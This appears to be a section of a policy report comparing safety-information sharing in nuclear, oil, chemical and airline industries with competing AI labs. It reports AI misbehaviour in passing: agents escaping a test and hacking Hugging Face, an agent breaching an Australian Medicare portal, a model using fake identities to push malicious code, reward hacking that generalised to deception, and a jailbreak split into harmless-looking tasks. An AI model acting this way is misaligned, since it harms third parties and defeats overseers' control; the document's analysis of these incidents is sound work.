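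Aircraft makers also have more to gain than airlines do from a rival's trouble. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025) studied share prices around eight incidents with Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024. Boeing's shares fell and those of Airbus and Embraer rose, while airlines' shares showed no significant effect. Investors expected Airbus to benefit even though an airline that wants to switch from Boeing may wait years for delivery. Customers of an AI lab can often switch much faster. The incidents were minor compared with the MAX crashes, so this result also fits the pattern that Ho and colleagues found among airlines.

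Airlines usually don't design the aircraft they fly, so they can share their operating experience without giving away the secrets of a manufacturer such as Boeing, most of which they don't have. A frontier AI lab usually both designs its models and runs them for customers, so it holds both the operating records and the design secrets. Businesses that buy models from several labs are more like airlines. They could compare failures with one another at little commercial cost, but they would see only the faults that appear in use, not those a lab finds before release.

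## What happened when oil and chemical companies tried to copy the nuclear model?

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon rig. The blowout killed 11 people and spilled about 5 million barrels of oil. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the presidential commission's final report on the disaster, considered whether oil companies should set up a body like INPO. Unlike the nuclear utilities of 1979, oil companies competed with one another.

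The commission recommended that oil companies copy the nuclear model, mainly because an accident at one company could hurt them all. After the spill, the government suspended deepwater drilling by every company, and early reports suggested that insurance premiums for deepwater rigs had risen by up to 50 percent. The government also controlled access to the oil under the seabed, so it could make membership of a safety body a condition of drilling. Its inspectors were unlikely to match the industry's expertise, because it couldn't pay the industry's salaries.

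The commission conceded that the nuclear model would not fit offshore oil exactly. In 2010, 26 utilities ran all of America's power reactors, which were at 66 fixed sites and used a few well-known designs. Offshore oil companies ranged from global corporations to small independents, and they kept moving to new places and trying new equipment. They wanted assurances that joint work on safety would not lead to antitrust claims. Michael Bromwich, then head of the federal offshore regulator, warned that companies might resist inspections that could expose their technical secrets to rivals.

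The nuclear industry was once fragmented too. Citing Rees, the commission noted that before Three Mile Island each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". An industry that is fragmented before a disaster can therefore still build a strong safety body afterward.

### How much of safety is proprietary?

The commission headed its chapter with a remark by Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, explaining why ExxonMobil shared its best practices with other companies: "Safety is not proprietary." The commission wanted companies to go further and let each other's experts help inspect their operations, with safeguards for proprietary information.

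The Deepwater Horizon accident supports Tillerson up to a point. Shortly before the blowout, the crew lowered the pressure inside the well to check whether oil or gas would leak in, and misread the result. A rival could learn from this mistake without finding out where BP hoped to drill next or what it would bid for a lease. But the cement meant to seal the well had repeatedly failed tests in the laboratory of its supplier, Halliburton, whose cementing business was worth $1.7 billion in 2009. Halliburton's competitors could have learned something about its product from a full explanation of those failures. Oil companies could therefore share many lessons with less commercial risk than their contractors could, much as airlines can share more freely than aircraft makers.

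Oil companies also had little to gain from a rival's accident. They sell into a world market, so a company gains few customers when a rival's well blows out, although it may be able to buy the rival's oilfields cheaply. Since shared fate was large, business stealing was small and leakage was moderate, warning a rival should often have been in a company's interest.

### The Center for Offshore Safety

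The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, was already planning its own deepwater safety programme when the commission reported, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The commission thought API was the wrong body to run one because it lobbied for the industry and had for years resisted a rule requiring every offshore company to have a safety management system. One industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost any operator could meet. API went ahead anyway and opened the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation in 2011.

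| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every US nuclear utility | Companies with 78 percent of US offshore activity in 2024 |
| Inspections | Teams of about 20, two-thirds of them borrowed from utilities | Outside audit firms that the Center accredits |
| Sharing | Anonymous lessons for members, and ratings of named plants for chief executives | Anonymous lessons for anyone, and statistics that don't name companies |
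| Lobbying | Separate from the industry's lobbying group | Part of API |

Nuclear utilities could not easily leave INPO because their mutual insurer required them to belong or show equivalent oversight, and by 2010 none had left. Oil companies have no similar requirement to join the Center. Bud's Offshore Energy, an independent blog on offshore safety, lists several important operators that do not belong. Only two drilling contractors belong, and Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, is not one of them. This is a large gap because contractors do at least 80 percent of the work offshore, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). World Oil (2022) reported that in 2021 the Center tried to attract more companies by letting API's members join without extra dues.

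Since the accident, federal rules have required each operator to have a safety management system and have it audited every three years, according to *Analysis of 4th Cycle SEMS Audits and CAPs* (2024) by BSEE, the safety regulator that the government created after the spill. The Center accredits the firms that do these audits, and there were five in 2022. Professional auditors may be as strict as INPO's teams, but unlike engineers on loan to INPO, they don't take what they have learned back to a competing company.

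The Center also publishes one-page anonymous accounts of incidents that its members send in. Russell Holmes, the Center's director, says recent ones describe a corroded pipe that fell during the removal of old equipment and a pulley assembly that failed during a heavy lift. Work crews can discuss such a case before starting a similar job.

The Center puts less pressure on poor performers than INPO does. In 2021 its operators completed an average of 89.2 percent of their planned safety-critical maintenance, inspection and testing, but one completed only 72.4 percent, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023). The Center's performance reports don't name companies. At INPO's annual conference, the head of a utility with a badly rated plant has to explain the problem to the other chief executives.

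Holmes reports that the Center's members had no deaths in 2023 and 51 percent fewer lifting incidents than in 2020. Lifting incidents peaked in 2020, so comparing against that year makes the fall look larger. The Center's figures also leave out much of the industry. Bud's Offshore Energy calculated that the figures included only 3 of the 12 work-related deaths offshore between 2020 and 2024. Most of the missing deaths happened at companies outside the Center, but one happened in 2024 during work for a member.

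A low death or injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. Before the Deepwater Horizon accident, BP reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. Recent death counts for the whole industry are also low. Bud's Offshore Energy counted none in US offshore oil and gas operations in 2023 or 2025, and one in 2024. Losses of control over a well are a more relevant warning. There were none in 2017 and four in 2021, when the rate per hour worked was almost twice its previous peak in 2013. With so few events, though, the rate can jump a lot by chance.

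The National Academies committee judged that the industry had become considerably better at managing the risk of a disaster since 2010. It attributed this partly to data sharing and partly to compulsory safety systems, stricter rules and better training. The committee relied on its own judgement because the data covered too short a period and were too incomplete to measure a trend. It also found no visible industry-wide commitment to improving safety culture, which had been one of the presidential commission's main aims.

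### What did Responsible Care achieve?

The chemical industry had faced a similar crisis in 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted it in 1989. Like INPO, Responsible Care was a response to the danger that one company's accident could hurt the whole industry, though it was not a direct copy. The proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

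Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which covered matters such as pollution, accidents and worker safety. The codes contained more than 100 practices but few measurable targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but could decide how much and how fast. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

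King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made members cleaner. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They counted dangerous chemicals more heavily, so a pound of the most toxic ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then compared each plant with others like it:

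relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type in that year

Suppose a plant emits 100 units when similar plants would emit 80, and a year later it emits 90 when they would emit 75. Its relative emissions have fallen from 20 to 15, so it has improved faster than its peers. King and Lenox put these differences on a common scale and combined them into a score for each company.

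Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than comparable companies that didn't, and King and Lenox found that members then improved more slowly. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but only non-members' rate of improvement increased after the programme began. King and Lenox concluded that some companies had joined for the sake of their reputation without doing the work the programme called for.

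The study's evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is stronger than its evidence that the programme slowed improvement down. The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed for fixed differences between companies. That analysis relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join the programme. Suppose local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey makes it cheaper for the owner to meet the programme's standards, and the owner joins. The owner's Louisiana plant then enters the programme too, for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. If membership reduces pollution, pollution at the Louisiana plant should fall relative to pollution at similar plants outside the programme.

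Gamper-Rabindran and Finger applied this idea to 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no such fall. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. Without the correction, members appeared to do much better than non-members, with air pollution falling by 11.8 percent a year in the 1990s compared with 2.6 percent.

The results for accidents are much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. Matching members with similar non-members instead lowered the estimate to 0.66. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but both methods suggest there was one.

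A company has more reason to prevent accidents than to reduce routine pollution, because an explosion can destroy its plant, while its neighbours bear much of the harm from emissions. The accident result is therefore more relevant to INPO than King and Lenox's better-known finding, which concerned whether companies kept a promise to pollute less. Neither study measured whether companies warned one another about hazards, but the accident study does suggest that a joint programme can help competing companies avoid accidents.

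Responsible Care may also have weakened the shared risk that led chemical companies to create it. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one company did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up Responsible Care. This was good for the other companies, but if investors stop blaming them for another company's accident, they have less to gain from helping to prevent it.

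The programme has since become stricter. Before 2002 no outsider had to certify that a company was following the codes, but the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, has made independent audits compulsory. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) lists a 24 percent fall in the most serious class of process accidents, such as leaks and fires, and a third straight year of record low injury rates. These figures cover only members, so they can't show whether the programme caused the improvement.

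### Was competition to blame?

King and Lenox thought INPO had three advantages over Responsible Care: it had fewer members, regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC could punish a utility that ignored INPO. Because INPO had all three, we can't tell how much each mattered by comparing it with Responsible Care. Some comparisons from the oil industry are better because the companies were equally competitive but something else differed.

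From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain had tightened its rules after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, requiring companies to show how they would control their main hazards. The United States did not require safety management systems until after the Deepwater Horizon accident, more than twenty years later. Deaths at work are an imperfect measure of how well companies manage disasters or share lessons. Still, weak government oversight can explain the difference in death rates more easily than rivalry between the companies can.

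After the spill, the government separated safety regulation from seabed leasing so that nobody responsible for promoting drilling would also police it. MMA's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) reports that the government has now combined BSEE, the safety regulator, with the leasing agency to form the MMA.

The trade association's control of the Center seems to have mattered too. BSEE pays for SafeOCS, a scheme in which a neutral body collects confidential reports of incidents and near misses. By 2023, companies with more than 90 percent of offshore production took part in its voluntary reporting, compared with about two-thirds for the Center. The companies were just as competitive in both schemes, so more will share when a neutral body holds the data, or perhaps when taking part requires less work. An earlier National Academies study suggested making the Center independent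 of API and making membership compulsory, according to WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further*.

Even so, SafeOCS took more than a decade to begin publishing consistent statistics. The National Academies committee blamed the delay on companies' fear of legal liability rather than of competitors, and a company with no competitors could also fear liability.

Fragmentation is harder to separate from competition because an industry with many small companies usually has more of both. The Gulf had about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors at the time of the earlier study. A small company loses little when the industry's reputation falls, so it can leave the work of protecting that reputation to others. Membership patterns fit this explanation. Many of the operators missing from the Center are smaller independents, and King and Lenox found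 that large, well-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care. If fear of losing secrets were the main obstacle, we would expect large companies with advanced technology to be the most reluctant to join. Frontier AI labs are few and well known, so fragmentation should be less of a problem for them.

The lack of sanctions probably weakened both programmes. Chemical companies could neglect the codes without risking expulsion, and oil companies can stay out of the Center without losing their insurance or leases. Competing airlines, which answer to a strong regulator, share safety data much more fully.

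Oil companies have cooperated closely when doing so revealed few of their secrets. In July 2010, four of the five largest committed $1 billion to a joint company that would keep equipment ready to contain a blown-out deepwater well. None of them had to admit a fault or let a rival inspect its rigs.

The oil and chemical industries show that a disaster and a shared fate are not enough to produce another INPO, but that competitors can still run safety programmes with some benefit. Neither industry tried peer review and ratings like INPO's, so their experience can't show whether competitors would accept them. Competition may be part of the reason neither tried, as Bromwich's warning about secrets suggests. If so, competition mainly affected what kind of body the companies were willing to build, and comparing that body's results under different conditions would not reveal this effect.

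## What would an AI lab lose by telling rivals about its failures?

Oil companies can describe many accidents without revealing commercial secrets. What an AI lab reveals depends on the kind of failure it reports and how fully it explains the cause.

### Six kinds of safety information

A lab gives away the least when it warns rivals about criminals and spies. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI model, Claude, to try to break into about thirty organisations. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Other labs could look for the same trick among their own users without learning anything about how Anthropic trains Claude. They might also have information to offer in return, since a group that one lab bans is likely to try another lab's model. The main danger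 is that a detailed report shows attackers how the lab caught them.

A lab usually loses little by reporting an incident if it sticks to what happened. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary science committee, described the incident to a British minister in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A rival could use such an account to check whether its own agents could escape in a similar way. It would also learn that OpenAI's agents could coordinate a break-in, but OpenAI could hardly have kept that secret from Hugging Face.

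Test results are more useful to rivals before a model is released than after. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions a British government test in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. Rivals can run such tests themselves once a model is on sale, but before then they could learn from the results what they will soon have to compete with. The test questions are sensitive too, because a lab could make the test useless by training its model on them. A lab can also turn down a test so that there are no results that might leak. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, though this doesn't show that Anthropic was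 worried about rivals.

Safeguards are the filters and monitoring systems a lab puts around a model. In early 2025 Anthropic described filters that cut the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden answers from 86 to 4.4 percent in its tests, but added about 24 percent to the computing power needed to run the model. A rival could use the design to save research time, and a design that needed less computing power would also save it money on every answer. Attackers could gain even more from a full description, so a lab has reason to share the details privately with other labs and publish less.

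An explanation of how training caused or fixed a fault is usually more useful to a rival than a report of the fault alone. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people. It traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other labs could use this explanation to avoid the same mistake, but they also learned something about how OpenAI trained its models.

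A fix can be even easier to copy. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive in other situations. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this wider deception, and a rival could add that instruction in one sentence. OpenAI and Anthropic published these findings anyway, so labs sometimes share information even when it helps rivals.

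Rivals may learn the most from evidence on the pace of progress, because it can show how far ahead a lab is and where its advances come from. The ratings below are rough judgements, since outsiders can't measure how much a leak harms a lab.

| Information | What a rival could do with it | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts | Look for the same attackers | Low |
| Incident reports | Check its own agents for the same behaviour | Low, if the report leaves out the cause |
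| Test results | Judge how capable a model is | Low after release, high before |
| Safeguards | Build the same protection sooner | Medium |
| Training methods | Avoid a failed experiment or copy a cure | High |
| Pace of progress | Measure a lab's lead and copy what is speeding it up | Very high |

The details that make an incident report useful also reveal how a lab works. A nuclear plant can't do much with a report that says only that a pump failed at another plant. An AI lab could safely tell rivals that its agent had bypassed a login page. But if it also explained that it had rewarded the agent too heavily for finishing tasks, and how it changed the reward, it would reveal a training method.

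### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

The clearest case of competition limiting disclosure is a study of Anthropic by METR, a California non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Anthropic showed METR a great deal of internal data but kept the right to redact anything that was not already public.

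METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists the missing evidence as key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

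Such details could plausibly help a rival. Suppose most of the speed-up came from agents that ran small training experiments, and the main bottleneck was choosing which results to trust. A rival that learned this could start using agents the same way and put its best people on the bottleneck the next day.

Outsiders needed the same evidence to judge the risk. In August, Anthropic told the public in a report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report called a figure above two plausible. METR used the private version to calculate that one leading indicator was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed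 the company's early warning threshold.

A British parliamentary committee then asked for the unredacted assessment. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, again because the information could speed up other developers, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety (Byrne, 2026).

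Anthropic's behaviour fits the reason it gave, though companies also redact things that embarrass them, and outsiders can't see what it removed here. It let METR read the evidence and publish an unwelcome conclusion about the threshold, but kept the details from the public, and so from its rivals. Similarly, METR (2026) had reviewed the full text of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, while the public saw a redacted version. Anthropic's refusal of Byrne's committee is harder to explain by competition alone, because the committee doesn't build AI models, though Anthropic may have feared a leak.

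Nuclear utilities routinely share figures on how well each plant performs, but the nearest equivalent at AI labs is the information they guard most closely. Yet labs might need this information about their rivals to restrain one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, restraint lasts only if companies quickly notice when a rival speeds up. In a letter, White recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". A lab that slowed down in response would want to know whether Anthropic had slowed down too.

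### Why a hint can be worth so much

A dispute over a mathematical proof in September 2026 shows how little information a rival may need. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A Millennium Prize problem, worth $1 million, asks whether their solutions always stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that part of the fluid reaches infinite speed.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, were using AI to look for blow-up in fluids under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says they succeeded with the related Euler equations on 15 August. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at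 a cost in the "millions of dollars" and announced a proof on 8 September. Quanta Magazine reports that this came 12 hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge made an announcement.

Buckmaster says he heard through Alpöge on 3 September that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. The word "forced" alarmed him because he knew of almost nobody else using that approach. He also wondered whether OpenAI had learned from the pair's private prompts to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Buckmaster's account in Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model had no access to the prompts but would not say whether it had been trained on user data.

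OpenAI denies seeing the unpublished work. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it also said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training. Buckmaster credits the ideas behind the method to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so OpenAI's model could have built on their work without his help.

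Outsiders can't tell who is right about the method, but even by OpenAI's account, a rumour that someone had solved two famous problems was enough to start a multimillion-dollar effort. A safety warning about a model's dangerous new ability can have the same effect.

The agents took 88 hours, according to Live Science. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. When people did all the research, someone who picked up a hint still needed months or years to develop it, so whoever had the idea first usually finished first. With thousands of agents, a rival may be able to catch up within days.

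A hint can also save a lot of money. Suppose twenty ways of fixing a training fault look equally promising, and each costs $2 million in computing power to test. A lab that tries them one at a time will spend $21 million on average to find the one that works, while a lab that already knows the answer will spend $2 million. A report that ruled out ten of them would cut the average to $11 million.

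But agents could also make secrets less valuable. The steel mills von Hippel studied traded know-how freely when a competent engineer could have worked it out anyway, and agents may be able to work out a great deal. If a rival could test all twenty remedies over a weekend for a few thousand dollars, a lab would gain little by keeping secret which one works. Hints are most valuable when ideas are easy to come up with and tests are slow or expensive, as tests often are when a lab trains a large model.

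A hint about safety may also be slower to exploit than a hint about mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so OpenAI's agents could find out whether they had succeeded, but a lab that copies a remedy for deception may need months to find out whether it works.

The dispute also shows why labs might distrust one another with confidential reports. Buckmaster couldn't verify what OpenAI had done with his prompts. A lab that sent OpenAI an account of a failed training run couldn't verify how OpenAI used it either.

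### What would customers and investors do?

A business that uses an AI model through its own software can sometimes switch to another lab's model in minutes by changing a few lines of code. Some cloud services sell models from several labs. But a new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so a careful business has to test its software again. A large company may also need a new contract and security approval, so switching can take months.

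AI labs' market shares can shift quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two labs with those growth rates began a year with equal revenue, the slower one would end it with about a quarter of their combined sales, even though its own sales had more than tripled. In such a fast-growing market, a lab can profit from a rival's scandal by winning new buyers, even if the rival keeps all its old ones.

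Investors give labs another reason to be careful about sharing bad news. The Next Web reported in September that OpenAI was preparing to go public, and that presenting the Navier–Stokes proof as evidence of fast progress had commercial value. News of a serious failure could lower a listed company's share price within hours, and American shareholders could sue if they thought the company had hidden an important problem from them. Its lawyers might therefore want to control every written account of a failure, even one meant only for other labs. They would also worry that a rival's employees might trade shares on the news before it became public.

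If a lab listed on a stock market, though, it might lose less by telling rivals about some of its failures. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose important risks, so rivals would hear about some failures anyway. Large funds also often own shares in many companies in the same industry. A fund that owned shares in two competing labs would gain little when one took customers from the other, but it would lose money if an accident hurt both.

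Safety can also be part of what a lab sells. Businesses want agents that won't delete their files or send confidential documents to strangers. A lab that learns how to make agents more reliable has a better product, so it has as much reason to keep the method secret as any other improvement. Airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals, so they give up less when they help one another avoid crashes.

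A company can share a safety advance without losing the reputation it brings. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use its patent for free, yet drivers still associated Volvo with safety for decades. Some of what labs know about safety also attracts few customers. A better test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would mostly protect people who don't buy the model, so a lab would lose few sales by giving the test away.

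### Does one lab's accident hurt the others?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, along with three other systems. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until mid-September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). OpenAI sent the notice as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent appeared to have obtained no personal details but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

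OpenAI could have described this breach without revealing anything valuable about its training. It was also slow to tell a government that doesn't compete with it, so rivalry alone can't explain the delay. Fear of embarrassment or punishment could have caused it, or confusion about whom to tell.

The government's response covered the whole industry. On 10 November it announced a new AI safety regulator that can impose "significant penalties". The government is also considering rules that would make AI companies report incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation of their models and publish their safety frameworks, and it plans to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the breach, so its rivals may face much the same new obligations as OpenAI itself. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)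 reports that the breach also intensified scrutiny of approvals for data centres, which all the labs need.

British politicians also scrutinised companies other than OpenAI. After the Hugging Face incident, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies were still enough. Later in September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) proposed asking all four companies about compulsory safety tests and how to prevent a race to the bottom.

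Even so, these incidents have harmed other labs much less than Three Mile Island harmed other utilities. The US government kept other companies' reactors shut after Three Mile Island and stopped other companies' drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Australia responded to the Medicare breach with plans for a law, and a rival could win customers from OpenAI long before that law affects the rival.

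New rules also affect some labs more than others. A large lab can spread compliance costs over more sales, and a lab that already allows outside evaluation has less to change. Some labs may want stricter rules. White's letter mentions an essay in which Amodei proposed principles for AI safety legislation, so Anthropic might not see all of Australia's plans as a loss.

The Australian government has agreed to consider a new offence for AI companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Acting on other labs' warnings would help a company show that it had taken such steps, so the offence would give it a reason to ask for them. But a warning that the company received and ignored could become evidence against it, so cautious lawyers might prefer that the company not receive warnings at all.

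Whether an accident helps or hurts the other labs probably depends on how serious it is, as Ho, Qiu and Tang found with airlines. Suppose a lab could warn a rival about a fault that might cause an embarrassing but minor failure. The rival's failure would bring the lab $200 million of new business and cost it $50 million through stricter rules. A warning that cut the yearly chance of failure by ten percentage points would therefore cost the lab an expected $15 million, before counting any leakage. If the fault could instead cause a disaster like the one in the earlier example, which would cost the lab $3 billion overall, a warning that cut the yearly chance by only half a percentage point would save the lab an expected $15 million.

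These figures are invented, and there is no good AI equivalent yet of the studies of airline shares. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when the Medicare breach was revealed, and Google's share price depends on many businesses besides AI. When more labs are listed, changes in their share prices after an accident at a rival should show whether investors expect them to gain or lose from it.

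## What safety information do competing AI labs share today?

Six AI companies have formally agreed to exchange safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that every member had signed the voluntary agreement. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to determine what the companies could share.

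### What the Forum's members exchange

Members can tell one another about weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). They can also share information about people who try to break into or tamper with models. The agreement also covers "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, attack computer networks or act on its own.

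A company may use the information it receives only for safety and security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Suppose Google tells Meta about a prompt that gets Google's model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Meta may try the prompt on its own model and block it, but may not use it to win Google's customers. This rule should reduce the harm from leakage. But Google would find it hard to check what Meta's engineers did with the knowledge, just as Buckmaster could not check what OpenAI had done with his prompts.

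The Frontier Model Forum has published no figures on how much its members share. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May the Forum added that the first year had brought "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it did not describe any. Confidentiality doesn't fully explain the lack of figures, because the airlines' shared database is also confidential, yet the public knows how many reports it can draw on.

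The Forum is also small. Its revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), and this had to cover research papers and expert meetings as well as information sharing. That is too little to pay for a staff the size of INPO's, which has about 300 employees, so the member companies' own staff would have to do any sorting and analysis of reports on INPO's scale.

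The agreement's examples mostly concern attackers and dangerous abilities, whereas much of what INPO collects concerns its members' own mistakes. A lab whose agent escaped from a test might report the escape under "model autonomy", but the agreement has no obvious place for explaining how the lab's engineers had set up the test badly, a mistake like that of the technician who fitted a pump part backwards. In its May paper, the Forum did recommend voluntary sharing for near misses, because it thought compulsory reporting should be reserved for more serious events. It also warned that companies would share less if they feared penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors.

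### Labs outside the agreement

The Forum's director told Congress in June that it still had six members (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, none of which was a Forum member.

The Forum admits only companies with a track record of safety, so some of the labs that most need its warnings may not qualify. By contrast, INPO can press even the worst performers to improve, because every reactor owner is a member. If an accident at xAI would lead to stricter rules for everyone, Google and OpenAI have a reason to warn xAI too. The Forum seems to accept this, since in February it planned to try sharing information with frontier labs that were not members, and in May it was still working on this.

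After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, more than 30 companies joined a separate security alliance led by the chip maker Nvidia, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). A warning that circulates in one group may not reach the other.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

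The closest labs have come to INPO's peer review was in the early summer of 2025, when Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab ran its own tests on models the other already sold. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. They published the results in August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

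Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, such as planning a terrorist attack in a simulated conversation. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on some jailbreak tests. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

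Each lab got a second assessment of its models from a rival that had no reason to be lenient. The exercise revealed little confidential information because any customer could already use the models, though each lab learned something about how the other tests for faults. It was much shallower than an INPO visit because neither lab inspected the other's training or unreleased models.

A commercial dispute did not stop the exercise. In early August, before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool in breach of its terms, according to Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025). But Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for safety tests.

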